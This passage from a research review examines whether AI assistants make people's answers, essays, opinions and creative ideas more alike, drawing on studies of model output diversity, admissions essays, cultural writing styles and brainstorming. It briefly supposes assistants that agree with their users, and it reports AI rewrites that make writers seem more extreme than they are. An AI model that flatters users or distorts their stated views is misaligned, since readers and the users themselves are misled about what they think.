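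Jiang and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They had 25 people rate each answer, and reward models predicted the ratings less well when people disagreed or found the answers about equally good. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since any prediction looks worse when there is little difference to predict. Preference tuning probably matters more for tone, where raters may well reward positivity, than for which tree or metaphor an assistant chooses.

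How a company tunes its model can still make a large difference to how much the answers vary. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The older one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, and the newer one did so in only 7.

### Settings and instructions

Default settings affect how often a model departs from its most likely answer. The main one is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At temperature T, the model raises each word's probability p to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If "river" has a probability of 0.90, "thief" 0.09 and a word that makes no sense 0.01, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The higher temperature makes "thief" more likely, but it also increases the risk of nonsense at every word the model writes.

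This is why more randomness did not solve the problem for Wenger and Kenett. In *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, a report on the journal version of their study, Dolan (2026) explains that higher temperatures made the answers more varied but quickly turned them into gibberish. Wu and colleagues also found that about half of Llama 2 Chat's reviews failed a basic coherence check at a temperature of 1.5 with no limit on unlikely words.

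Asking for originality works somewhat better. When Wenger and Kenett told models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score, the average distance between models' uses for an object rose from 0.46 to 0.58, well short of the 0.74 between people. Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, and 44% of the answers were durian. In *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to make models more creative, some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas remained alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the embeddings became much more varied, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be due to chance.

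Many recent models reason step by step before they answer, which is another default that makes answers less varied. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn this reasoning off, and 22 gave more conventional answers when it was left on.

### The variety of factual claims

The evidence is more encouraging for factual information. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each. They split the answers into 70 million separate claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of different claims on each topic:

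D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims that have meaning i. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If one claim makes up 85% of its output and the other three make up 5% each, it scores about 1.8.

Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones in three of the four model families, with Alibaba's Qwen as the exception. GPT-5, the most varied model tested, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic. Retrieval, which supplies a model with passages from web pages before it answers, added about 657 effective claims to an average of 940. Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones, perhaps because large models memorize more of their training text.

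Every model nevertheless gave less varied information than a basic web search. Up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic contained an average of 3,110 effective claims. The University of Copenhagen's September press release on the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5's information as at least 18.7% less varied than Google's. This reverses the comparison. The search results were 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's answers, which makes GPT-5's answers about 15.7% less varied.

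Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, so the search figure describes what is available more than what people take in. The same is true of the models' figures, since hardly anyone asks a question in 200 ways. The measure also doesn't account for whether claims are true, so a model that invents facts could score well.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in creative answers. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the test of uses for an object, the average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32. The study did not control for answer length, so changes in length may explain some of the decline.

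Both trends could be real, because Wright and colleagues pooled one model's answers to many differently worded requests, while Patel and colleagues compared different models' answers to identical requests. Each new model could contain more knowledge than the last while its answers become more like its competitors'. Parikh's results also vary by company. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than their predecessors, but several of Anthropic's recent Claude models gave less conventional ones.

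### From answers to users

In all of these studies, researchers chose the requests and sent them in a fixed form. Real users ask different questions and add their own details. If Ana tells an assistant that her shop depends on deliveries, and Ben says that his children cycle to school, they may get different advice about closing the main street. An assistant that tends to agree with its users could give them answers that differ even more.

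Users also edit or ignore an assistant's answers, or ask for alternatives. Suppose one person in five accepts an assistant's first suggestion for a tree, and everyone else chooses as the students in Parikh's comparison did. The share naming oak would be 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 31%, or about 44%, compared with 31% among the unaided students and 95% among the models. The real figure would also depend on how the suggestion affects people who don't accept it, since seeing "oak" might make them more likely to choose it, or prompt them to look for something less obvious.

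## Are essays written with assistants more alike?

In an early controlled experiment, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He tested whether people who get suggestions from the same language model write more similar essays. They hired 38 experienced writers to give their opinions, in about 300 words, on questions from a *New York Times* series for students, such as "What are the most important things students learn at school?" In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, each on a different topic. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but had also tuned InstructGPT on human feedback. With either model, writers could press the tab key to get five suggested continuations, then accept one, edit it or ignore them all.

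The writers used both models often. They asked for suggestions about nine times per essay, though the instructions required only five, and they accepted one about 70% of the time. The models supplied roughly a third of the text and, in a typical essay, about 40% of the key points.

The table compares 100 essays from each writing method. Similarity measures how much wording two essays share in summaries of their key points, on a scale from 0 to 1.

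| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Share of five-word phrases that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Only InstructGPT made a statistically reliable difference, and it was small. The key points of essays written with it were about 8% more similar to one another than those of essays written alone. Many of the phrases that recurred in the InstructGPT essays echoed the question, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports", which appeared 11 times.

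The software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' words from the model's. The extra similarity came almost entirely from the model. InstructGPT's five suggestions resembled one another more than GPT-3's did, and its contributions to different essays were more alike. The phrases writers typed themselves were as varied as in essays written alone. Their own key points were equally varied with either model, but the researchers couldn't fairly compare these with the points in unaided essays, because a writer with help supplies only some of the points. Comparing the two models wouldn't reveal whether having any assistant changes which arguments people think of.

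The essays therefore became more similar, with little sign that the writers had begun to think alike. Each essay took only about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show what effect months of writing with an assistant would have.

### Writers from two cultures

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked whether an assistant also draws writers towards one culture's way of writing. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had always lived in their country of birth. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey after the cursor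 and were at most ten words long. Those suggestions made up about half of the Indian participants' text and 42% of the Americans'.

Indian and American pieces on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Pieces by people from the same country also became more alike, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. These effect sizes are more informative than the study's significance tests, which treated 6,960 pairs of pieces as independent although they came from only 118 people.

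Agarwal and colleagues compared Indian and American writers who had suggestions to writers from the other country who had none. Suggestions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian writing.

A program that guessed a writer's country from the text was right 90.6% of the time for pieces written without suggestions and 83.5% of the time for pieces written with them. Accuracy fell much more, from 83% to 60%, for the email to a boss, which mentions no dishes or festivals that could reveal the country. Guessing "Indian" every time would have scored 55% on that task. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because suggestions reduced grammatical errors by about as much in both groups.

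People's choice of topics changed less clearly. The model's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and three Indian participants with suggestions wrote about sushi, while none of those without them did. But the share who wrote about Christmas, the first festival it suggested, hardly rose, from 3 in 24 to 5 in 36. The descriptions changed more. One unaided account of Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and honouring cows, while an account written with suggestions described lights, sweets, new clothes and a happy time with family, which could fit a festival almost anywhere.

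Suggestions also made each Indian writer's vocabulary more varied, which removed the difference in variety between the Indian and American pieces.

### College application essays

Moon and colleagues found a similar combination in a much larger set of essays. They compared personal statements written before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 by 372,793 applicants to four American universities. Applicants have strong reasons to sound like themselves in these essays, because they are describing an experience or interest that sets them apart, the essay can affect whether they get in, and having an assistant write it may break the rules.

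The study measured diversity within essays as well as between them.

| What the researchers compared | Level | Change after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| The words in an essay | Within | More varied |
| The ideas in an essay's sentences | Within | Less varied |
| Whole essays by different applicants | Between | More alike |

The team registered its prediction in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result. An early version, *Impersonal Statements*, found the pattern among 83,160 applicants, and the pattern held when the researchers extended the study to all four universities. But with so many essays, even a tiny change would be statistically reliable, so the sample size is not evidence that the changes were large.

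An essay can use a wider range of words and still contain fewer ideas. An applicant who calls herself resilient in the first paragraph, tenacious in the second and undaunted in the third has used three words for one idea. In people's own writing, varied words and varied ideas tend to go together, since a new subject usually needs new vocabulary. Moon and colleagues found that this link was weaker or even reversed in language models' writing, a separation they call "semantic disjunction".

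Three controlled experiments support the conclusion that assistants cause this pattern. The Greek newspaper To Vima describes experiments in which students uploaded admissions essays written before 2022, then used AI either to revise them or to generate new ones. In both cases, the essays used more varied words but less varied ideas, and they became more alike. Revised essays stayed more distinct than generated ones, so students probably lose less of what makes an essay their own when they ask AI to edit their story than when they ask it to write one from scratch.

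Experts on creativity rated the later essays as more creative despite the lost variety, and the variety of an essay's words predicted their ratings better than the variety of its ideas did. Georgetown University's *AI Is Creative. But Can It Replace Human Creativity?* explains that people have come to associate varied words with original thinking because the two have usually gone together. The article also describes the higher-rated essays as ones that "used ChatGPT", but the comparison was by date, and some later applicants had no help from ChatGPT.

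People and an AI rater still preferred essays with varied words when they considered many essays together, which should have made repetition across essays easier to notice. An applicant who uses an assistant may therefore be rewarded for an essay that resembles everyone else's.

### What an essay reveals about its author's thinking

The fall in variety within essays does not necessarily mean that their authors' thinking has narrowed, because an essay may contain only a small part of what its author considered. Suppose a student thinks about writing on her grandmother's shop, a chess tournament and learning to swim, and chooses the shop. ChatGPT then helps her cut a paragraph that wanders off the subject. The cut makes the remaining sentences more alike, but it doesn't change the fact that she considered three subjects.

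Another student might accept the first subject ChatGPT proposes and fill his essay with a range of anecdotes it suggests. His essay would score higher for variety, even though he considered only one subject and came up with few of the anecdotes himself.

Variety within a short essay isn't always desirable, either. The main application form used by American colleges allows 650 words, so sticking to one story is often good advice. A drop in the variety of ideas could therefore mean that applicants were thinking more narrowly or that they had become better at editing.

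The study also compared different people before and after ChatGPT's release, so it could not follow changes in anyone's thinking.

### Style without the writer

An assistant can also make texts more alike while keeping most of their content. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, analysed more than 880,000 texts. It provides much of the evidence on writing style for the homogenization thesis.

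In one experiment, researchers had three language models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before ChatGPT's release. They asked the models to rephrase the texts in some cases and only to improve grammar and syntax in others. They then scored each text for complexity and report that rewriting produced statistically significant reductions of 21% to 50% in the variance of the scores. Because variance is based on squared distances, this means the scores were typically about 11% to 29% closer to the average.

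The variance fell reliably in ten of the twelve main comparisons. In one of the other two, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, it rose by 23%.

Sourati and colleagues conclude that the rewriting largely preserved meaning. When they compared embeddings of each original and its rewritten version, 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. But such scores can be high even for unrelated texts. Liu and Shu found with Reddit comments that some embedding models score these above 0.9. The examples are more reassuring. In one story, a prisoner is still strapped to a chair after rewriting under a dozen different instructions, although the straps creak in the original and squeak in every rewritten version.

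Writers' traits were harder to predict from the rewritten texts. The researchers trained programs to predict traits such as age, gender, personality and political affiliation from the original texts, then tested them on the rewritten versions. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that accounts for both wrong guesses and missed cases. The average score fell by about 0.06. For political affiliation, it fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. For age group, it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from guessing.

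Rewriting also made the programs more likely to classify authors as older, male and Democratic, regardless of who had written the text. The programs may have lost some accuracy because they were trained only on original texts, and they might have picked up new clues if trained on rewritten ones. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate program on the pieces written with suggestions. It still had more trouble telling Indians from Americans than the program trained on pieces written without them.

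Sourati and colleagues see this as a loss for psychologists and doctors, who use people's language to study personality or detect depression. It also offers some protection to people who don't want an employer to guess their age or politics from a cover letter.

### Writing published online

If assistants reduce differences in style, writing on the internet should have become more uniform since 2022. Sourati and colleagues looked for this in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. In all three, the monthly variance in writing complexity fell faster after ChatGPT's release.

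The link to ChatGPT is stronger in some of these cases than in others. Variance among the abstracts was already falling before the release and fell faster afterward. Only the news articles showed a sudden drop at the release. The researchers also used a Granger test to check whether adding the share of AI-written text in earlier months predicted later variance better than past variance alone. It did for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. The result for the stories is fragile because that test used each of the preceding 20 months, and the data covered only two years after the release.

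Scimex's press summary *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes greater AI use as reducing the complexity of language. The study it covers measured how much complexity varied between texts, not their average complexity.

Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, found no clear loss of variety in online news. They compared about 33,000 articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024, across 20 English-speaking countries. The share of different words in each run of 50, averaged across the article, was 0.880 in 2018 and 0.881 in 2024. A second measure was nearly unchanged, and a third, which counts how far a text runs before its words become repetitive, rose from 214 to 255. Meanwhile, the share of words typical of language models, such as "delve", rose from 0.23% to 0.35%.

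This doesn't contradict the findings on style, because all three measures assess variety within a single article. If every newspaper printed the same article and it used a rich vocabulary, lexical diversity would be high even though the newspapers were identical. Fitterer and colleagues doubt that their measures are suited to detecting homogenization in large collections.

Their results fit fairly well with the admissions study, in which word variety within texts also rose and the losses appeared only when the researchers looked at ideas or compared different authors. An effect may also be unusually hard to find in news, because many articles have professional editors and a house style makes journalists sound alike whether or not they use an assistant.

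### Problems with before-and-after comparisons

Other things besides ChatGPT changed between the earlier and later essays. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a study of 81,663 applications to one selective American university, lists several alternative explanations. During the pandemic, many universities stopped requiring test scores, which can change who applies. Applicants then returned to ordinary schooling and had different experiences to write about. The Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* barred universities from considering race as such but left applicants free to describe how race had affected their lives.

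The ruling's effect is especially hard to separate from ChatGPT's because applicants in the 2023–24 cycle were the first to apply under the new rules and the first to have ChatGPT for the whole application season. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, a version of Moon and colleagues' study, reports particularly large changes among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities. Assistants may have affected these applicants more because their usual way of writing was further from the models', as with the Indian writers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. But if more minority applicants decided to write about race after the ruling, their essays could also have become more alike without any assistant.

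The ruling can't explain why the controlled experiments produced the same pattern, since the students in them started from older essays and the researchers introduced the AI. The experiments make it likely that assistants contributed to the change in real applications, but how much is harder to say.

Researchers also don't know who used an assistant. Lee and colleagues estimated use by comparing each essay with thousands they generated with GPT-4o. Estimated use rose sharply in 2024, with larger increases among applicants whose low income qualified them for a fee waiver. In most essays, the estimated share of AI-like text was small. Among those with any detectable amount, a score above 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 put an essay in the top third. The researchers warn that these scores can reveal trends but can't identify individual users, and a heavily edited essay may show few traces of AI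 use.

Without knowing what share of writers used an assistant, we cannot tell a large effect on a few people from a small effect on many, as the earlier formula for mixed populations shows. For example, either could lower the average distance between essays from 0.60 to 0.57.

| | Few users, large effect | Many users, small effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants using an assistant | 20% | 60% |
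| Distance between two users' essays | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Distance between a user's and a non-user's | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| Average distance in the whole pool | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The two pools look the same today, but if everybody started using an assistant in the same way, the average distance would fall to 0.25 in the first and only to 0.55 in the second.

Lee and colleagues also found that the basic linguistic features of essays, such as vocabulary and readability, became more similar after 2023. This is compatible with a rise in word variety, because if applicants with a limited vocabulary catch up with the rest, the average rises and the differences shrink.

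An essay that impresses a creativity expert won't necessarily help its author get into university. The researchers found that applicants with higher estimated AI use had a lower predicted chance of admission, particularly if they were poorer, even after accounting for grades and test scores. Admissions staff may recognize and dislike the style, or applicants who rely on assistants may have weaker applications in ways the data don't capture.

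### Arguments and opinions

Personal statements reveal little about whether people are coming to argue for the same things. The 2023 experiment with InstructGPT is more relevant because its writers had to take a position. Their arguments became somewhat less varied, as did their wording. To compare the arguments, the researchers first had a language model summarize each essay's key points, which would have removed much of the difference in style.

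Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a larger effect on the positions people expressed. Extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. If those writers would otherwise have split between yes and no, their essays converged on the middle. But people without a firm view may also be more willing to let an assistant write for them, which could explain some of the increase.

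Abdulhai and colleagues also had models revise essays that people had written in 2021, before assistants were widely available. Human revisions moved the essays' embeddings by small amounts in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in one direction, into an area that no human essay had occupied. This happened even when the models were told to correct only grammar. The researchers interpret the shift as a change of meaning, whereas Sourati and colleagues found that rewritten texts keep their content. The embeddings also reflect tone and phrasing, so part of the shift could be stylistic.

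How readers perceive a writer's opinions is a separate question. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of those three responses, and participants could edit it to reflect their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own.

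About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs, without knowing how they had been written, and judged the writers. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI-assisted versions made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Readers also thought them friendlier, more optimistic and better educated.

The writers also came across as more alike on 22 of the 29 characteristics in the study, partly because the AI changed readers' impressions most for people whose own writing was weakest on a given characteristic. Writers who had sounded unsure of themselves gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3.

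Ana's and Ben's letters to the council would then differ less in tone but more in position. Ana, who leans mildly against closing the main street, would sound firmly against it, and Ben would sound firmly in favour. A councillor who read both letters would see two people confident in opposite views, although both have doubts and neither has changed their mind.

The two experiments gave the models different information, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the rise in neutral essays. Röttger and colleagues always supplied the writer's position, so the model had a side to argue for. A person who gives an assistant only the question is more likely to get an answer that presents both sides. The same assistant might therefore make essays more alike among undecided people and less alike among committed ones, though neither study tested this directly.

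Writers did not want to seem more extreme, yet warning them that AI could have this effect made no reliable difference to how often they edited its text or preferred it to their own. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't work either. Generating several versions and automatically choosing the one that seemed closest to the writer's position cut the added extremity by more than half. But writers then preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%, because the chosen versions also lost some of the confidence and clarity they had liked.

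Participants might have edited more carefully if they had been writing to an employer or under their own names. Still, the study is good evidence that readers can't safely infer people's opinions from text an assistant helped write, even when the writers approved it.

The altered text can also affect what readers believe. In a follow-up with 7,996 people, AI-written paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the writer's position, on a 100-point scale, than paragraphs people had written alone. The advantage was 2.9 points when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, but there was no significant advantage when it had barely changed that impression.

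## Does help with creative work make a group's ideas more similar?

The belief that assistants help individuals but make the group's ideas more similar comes largely from *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). The researchers asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story, suitable for teenagers and young adults, about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to receive no help, the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence plot summary that writers could read but not copy and paste. Almost nine in ten of those who could request an idea did so.

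Another 600 people each read six stories, without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas, and rated them on nine-point scales. The novelty score combined ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score combined ratings of how well the story suited its audience, how feasible it would be to turn it into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to do so.

Compared with writing alone, access to one idea raised the stories' novelty by 5.4% and usefulness by 3.7%, and access to five raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. Less creative writers gained the most. Before writing, everyone had taken a creativity test that asked them to name ten unrelated words. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, which put their stories level with those of high scorers. The ideas made little difference to the high scorers.

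The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale where 100 means identical, solo writers' stories scored about 90, and access to one idea added 0.87 points. That increase was 10.7% of the 8.1-point range of the solo writers' scores. Similarity itself rose by only about 1%, not by 10.7% as some later papers report. But the 1% figure understates the change, because any two adventure stories have a lot in common. The distance from the group's average, which is 100 minus the similarity, fell about 9%, from about 10 to 9.2.

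Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer can produce a better story by using AI, but if they all do, readers have less varied stories to choose from.

In this experiment, the quality of individual stories rose, but people's stories differed less from one another. Each person wrote only one story, so the experiment did not measure how varied any one person's ideas were. A writer who read five plots could have produced a better story by considering more possibilities than she would have alone, or by taking the first plot and looking no further.

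Anderson and colleagues' brainstorming study measured how similar ideas were both within and between people. They analysed the ideas of 33 people, who suggested improvements to a stuffed toy and a jigsaw puzzle, and imagined the consequences of impossible events, such as a fog that hides everything but people's feet. The researchers gave participants eight minutes for each task and told them to think of ideas that nobody else would. Each person's own ideas were about as different from one another with ChatGPT as with the deck of cards, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT gives different users similar ideas (homogenization) rather than making each user fixate on a few (narrowing).

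That conclusion is tentative, because a study of 33 people could easily miss a modest change within each person. The study also compared ChatGPT with the cards instead of with no help, so if the cards made people's ideas unusually varied, the comparison would exaggerate ChatGPT's effect. An earlier experiment, in *Directed Diversity* (2021), gives some reason to doubt that they did, because people who received random prompts wrote messages about exercise that were just as repetitive as those of people who received none.

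### The average effect

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334. This measure divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average:

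d = (average similarity with AI − average similarity without AI) / standard deviation

Work made with AI was therefore about a third of a standard deviation more similar to other people's work. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a random piece made with AI will have a higher similarity score than a random piece made without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

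An effect of 0.334 does not mean that a third of the variety disappeared. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, similarity rose by 0.87 points, which is slightly more than half a standard deviation (the standard errors imply one of about 1.6 points among solo writers). Yet the distance from the group's average fell by only about 9%.

The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. The analysis found no clear differences among the other three kinds of task, which were writing, visual art and very open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer good answers, so people may be more inclined to accept the obvious ones an assistant proposes.

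Comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common showed a small but statistically significant loss of diversity, which makes it less likely that the effect exists only in laboratories. But there were few such studies, and they have the same problem as the research on admissions essays, because other things also changed over those years. The results also don't show directly that people "think alike", as the title puts it, because most of the studies compared what people produced while they had access to AI.

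An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger loss of diversity. It estimated that help from AI made people's work 0.27 standard deviations more creative but 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that loss corresponds to 73% instead of 59%.

The larger figure is less reliable. It comes from only six results in four papers, and two of the six are from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Leaving out one outlier reduces the estimate from 0.86 to 0.66. One of the papers may not belong, because it appears to compare people's stories with stories that 60 language models wrote by themselves. Models' own answers are usually more alike than people's, so including them would exaggerate the effect on people who write with help.

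De Rooij and Biskjaer were also able to include studies from the following months and a wider range of tasks. Some of the remaining difference may come from how studies calculate d. One study might divide by the standard deviation of scores for individual stories and another by that of scores for pairs of stories, which can give different values of d for the same loss of diversity. The newer estimate is the better guide to the average effect, but results vary so much between tasks that it is of little use for predicting the effect on any particular one.

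### Shared suggestions

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, each time a writer clicked for a new idea, GPT-4 received the same one-sentence request for a plot on the writer's topic. Writers could not change the request or reply to the answer. Because models tend to give similar answers to the same request, many writers probably read similar plots.

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, tested whether more varied plots would prevent the loss of variety. They invented ten personas with different cultures, interests and ways of thinking, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots as each persona about an adventure on another planet. The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, in whose plots the characters learn to communicate with aliens through balloon animals. Plots from different personas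 had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for 30 plots that GPT-4 wrote from Doshi and Hauser's original request.

Next, 97 people wrote stories, some alone and others with access to one plot or up to five, chosen at random from all 300. The table shows how much more similar the stories written with access to plots were than those written alone.

| Help available | Same request for everyone (Doshi and Hauser) | Ten personas (Wan and Kalman) |
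|---|---|---|
| One idea | +0.87 | −0.49 |
| Up to five ideas | +0.72 | −0.36 |

With the personas, neither change was statistically significant. Wan and Kalman say their experiment was too small to detect modest effects reliably. Their results still make an increase as large as Doshi and Hauser's unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval for one plot runs from about −1.4 to +0.4. The evidence that varied plots made the stories more diverse than unaided ones is weaker. An analysis of every pair of stories found greater diversity for people with one plot, but this result was no longer reliable when the researchers used a single average for each story.

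The personas may not fully explain why the plots were more varied. Wan and Kalman used a newer model and asked for 31 plots at a time, so earlier plots could influence later ones. The comparison plots came from 30 separate requests. The experiment also had no group that received uniform plots. It compared the stories' similarity but not their quality, so it doesn't show whether the writers still benefited.

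Whatever made the plots more varied, people who received them did not write more similar stories. This fits the explanation that much of the similarity in earlier experiments came from everyone receiving similar suggestions. Suppose half the writers base their story on the plot they receive, and any two writers have an 80% chance of receiving the same plot. The chance that two writers base their stories on the same plot is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. If the assistant were equally likely to give each of ten plots, the chance would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.5%, even though half the writers would still use the plot they received.

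### Dividing the work

Nguyen and colleagues varied both the source of the suggestions and how much of the work people did themselves. In four tasks, participants proposed a creative scientific hypothesis, for example to explain why the stars were disappearing one by one. In four others, they wrote a story of three to five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The researchers collected about 50 answers for each task in each of eleven settings.

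In one setting, people worked alone. The other ten settings paired each of five ways of dividing the work with each of two kinds of AI. The five ways were copying the AI's answer, editing its draft, giving it a human draft to finish, giving it human ideas to write up, and writing up its ideas. The AI was either a single model or a mixture of five models with many personas. For the copying settings, the researchers used the AI's answers directly, without participants.

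Copying a single model reduced the variety of ideas the most. People working alone suggested that an artist was erasing an illusion, a cloud was passing in front of the stars, or aliens were draining their energy. The model's sample answers all involved dark matter or something like it, in the form of an invisible sheet, a sheet of living organisms, or a living wave.

Diversity held up best when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answers. With a single model, this setting produced more varied hypotheses than people working alone did, and only slightly less varied stories. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the answers, diversity was lower for both hypotheses and stories.

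Using a mixture of models and personas increased diversity most when people contributed least. When people copied the AI's answers, diversity rose by about 45% of the level among people working alone. The gain was 13% to 18% when people contributed ideas or a draft and the AI produced the final version. When people produced the final version, the change ranged from a loss of 2% to a gain of 14%.

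Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether their embeddings matched human judgements. For two of the hypothesis tasks, three people sorted each new set of 20 answers into groups of nearly identical hypotheses.

| How people worked | Distinct hypotheses per 20 answers | Diversity by embeddings (people alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Copying one model | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| Copying a mixture | 7.2 | 0.95 |
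| Writing from one model's ideas | 7.7 | 0.98 |
| Writing from a mixture's ideas | 8.5 | 1.05 |

Shared suggestions can't be the whole explanation, because people who wrote from one model's ideas produced hypotheses about as varied as those of people working alone. The form of the suggestions may have made the difference. In the hypothesis study, the AI offered several ideas at once, each only three to five words long, and people had to turn them into a hypothesis, whereas GPT-4 gave Doshi and Hauser's writers a complete plot. Anderson and colleagues likewise suspect that ChatGPT's ideas homogenize people's work partly because the ideas already look finished.

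Other experiments seem to favour the opposite division of labour. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), a review by Doshi, Hauser and two other researchers of four of their own studies, recommends that people take the lead in coming up with ideas. In an experiment modelled on the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest, AI reduced diversity when it helped generate captions, but not when it only helped choose among captions that people had written. In a story-writing experiment, when people developed the ideas and left the drafting to AI, the stories were nearly as varied as those of people working alone.

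These findings can be reconciled if the effect on similarity depends on how much of the content people leave to the AI. Choosing a caption adds no content, and the AI has little to invent when a writer has already worked out a story in detail, but a writer who provides only a brief idea lets it choose the characters, events and ending. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varies how detailed people's instructions are and keeps everything else the same.

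An assistant can also ask questions and leave the content to its user. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that questions could broaden the diversity of people's ideas, whereas suggestions could restrict it. The effect varied by task, and suggestions were less restrictive when people were inventing products, because they first had to identify a real need. This seems at odds with the meta-analysis, where tasks with a defined problem showed the strongest homogenization, so the type of task alone does not reliably predict the size of the effect.

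Nguyen and colleagues built a formula that predicts diversity from the share of people who use the AI (x) multiplied by its influence on their answers (λ). It predicts the same diversity when 80% of people use an AI with an influence of 0.25 as when 20% of people copy everything from it, because the product is 0.2 in both cases. On settings not used to fit it, the formula's average error was about half that of a formula based on adoption alone.

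People may not choose the kind of help that preserves diversity. In another experiment on the hypothesis tasks, participants could decide whether to accept help, with 50 people in each condition.

| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas to write up | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

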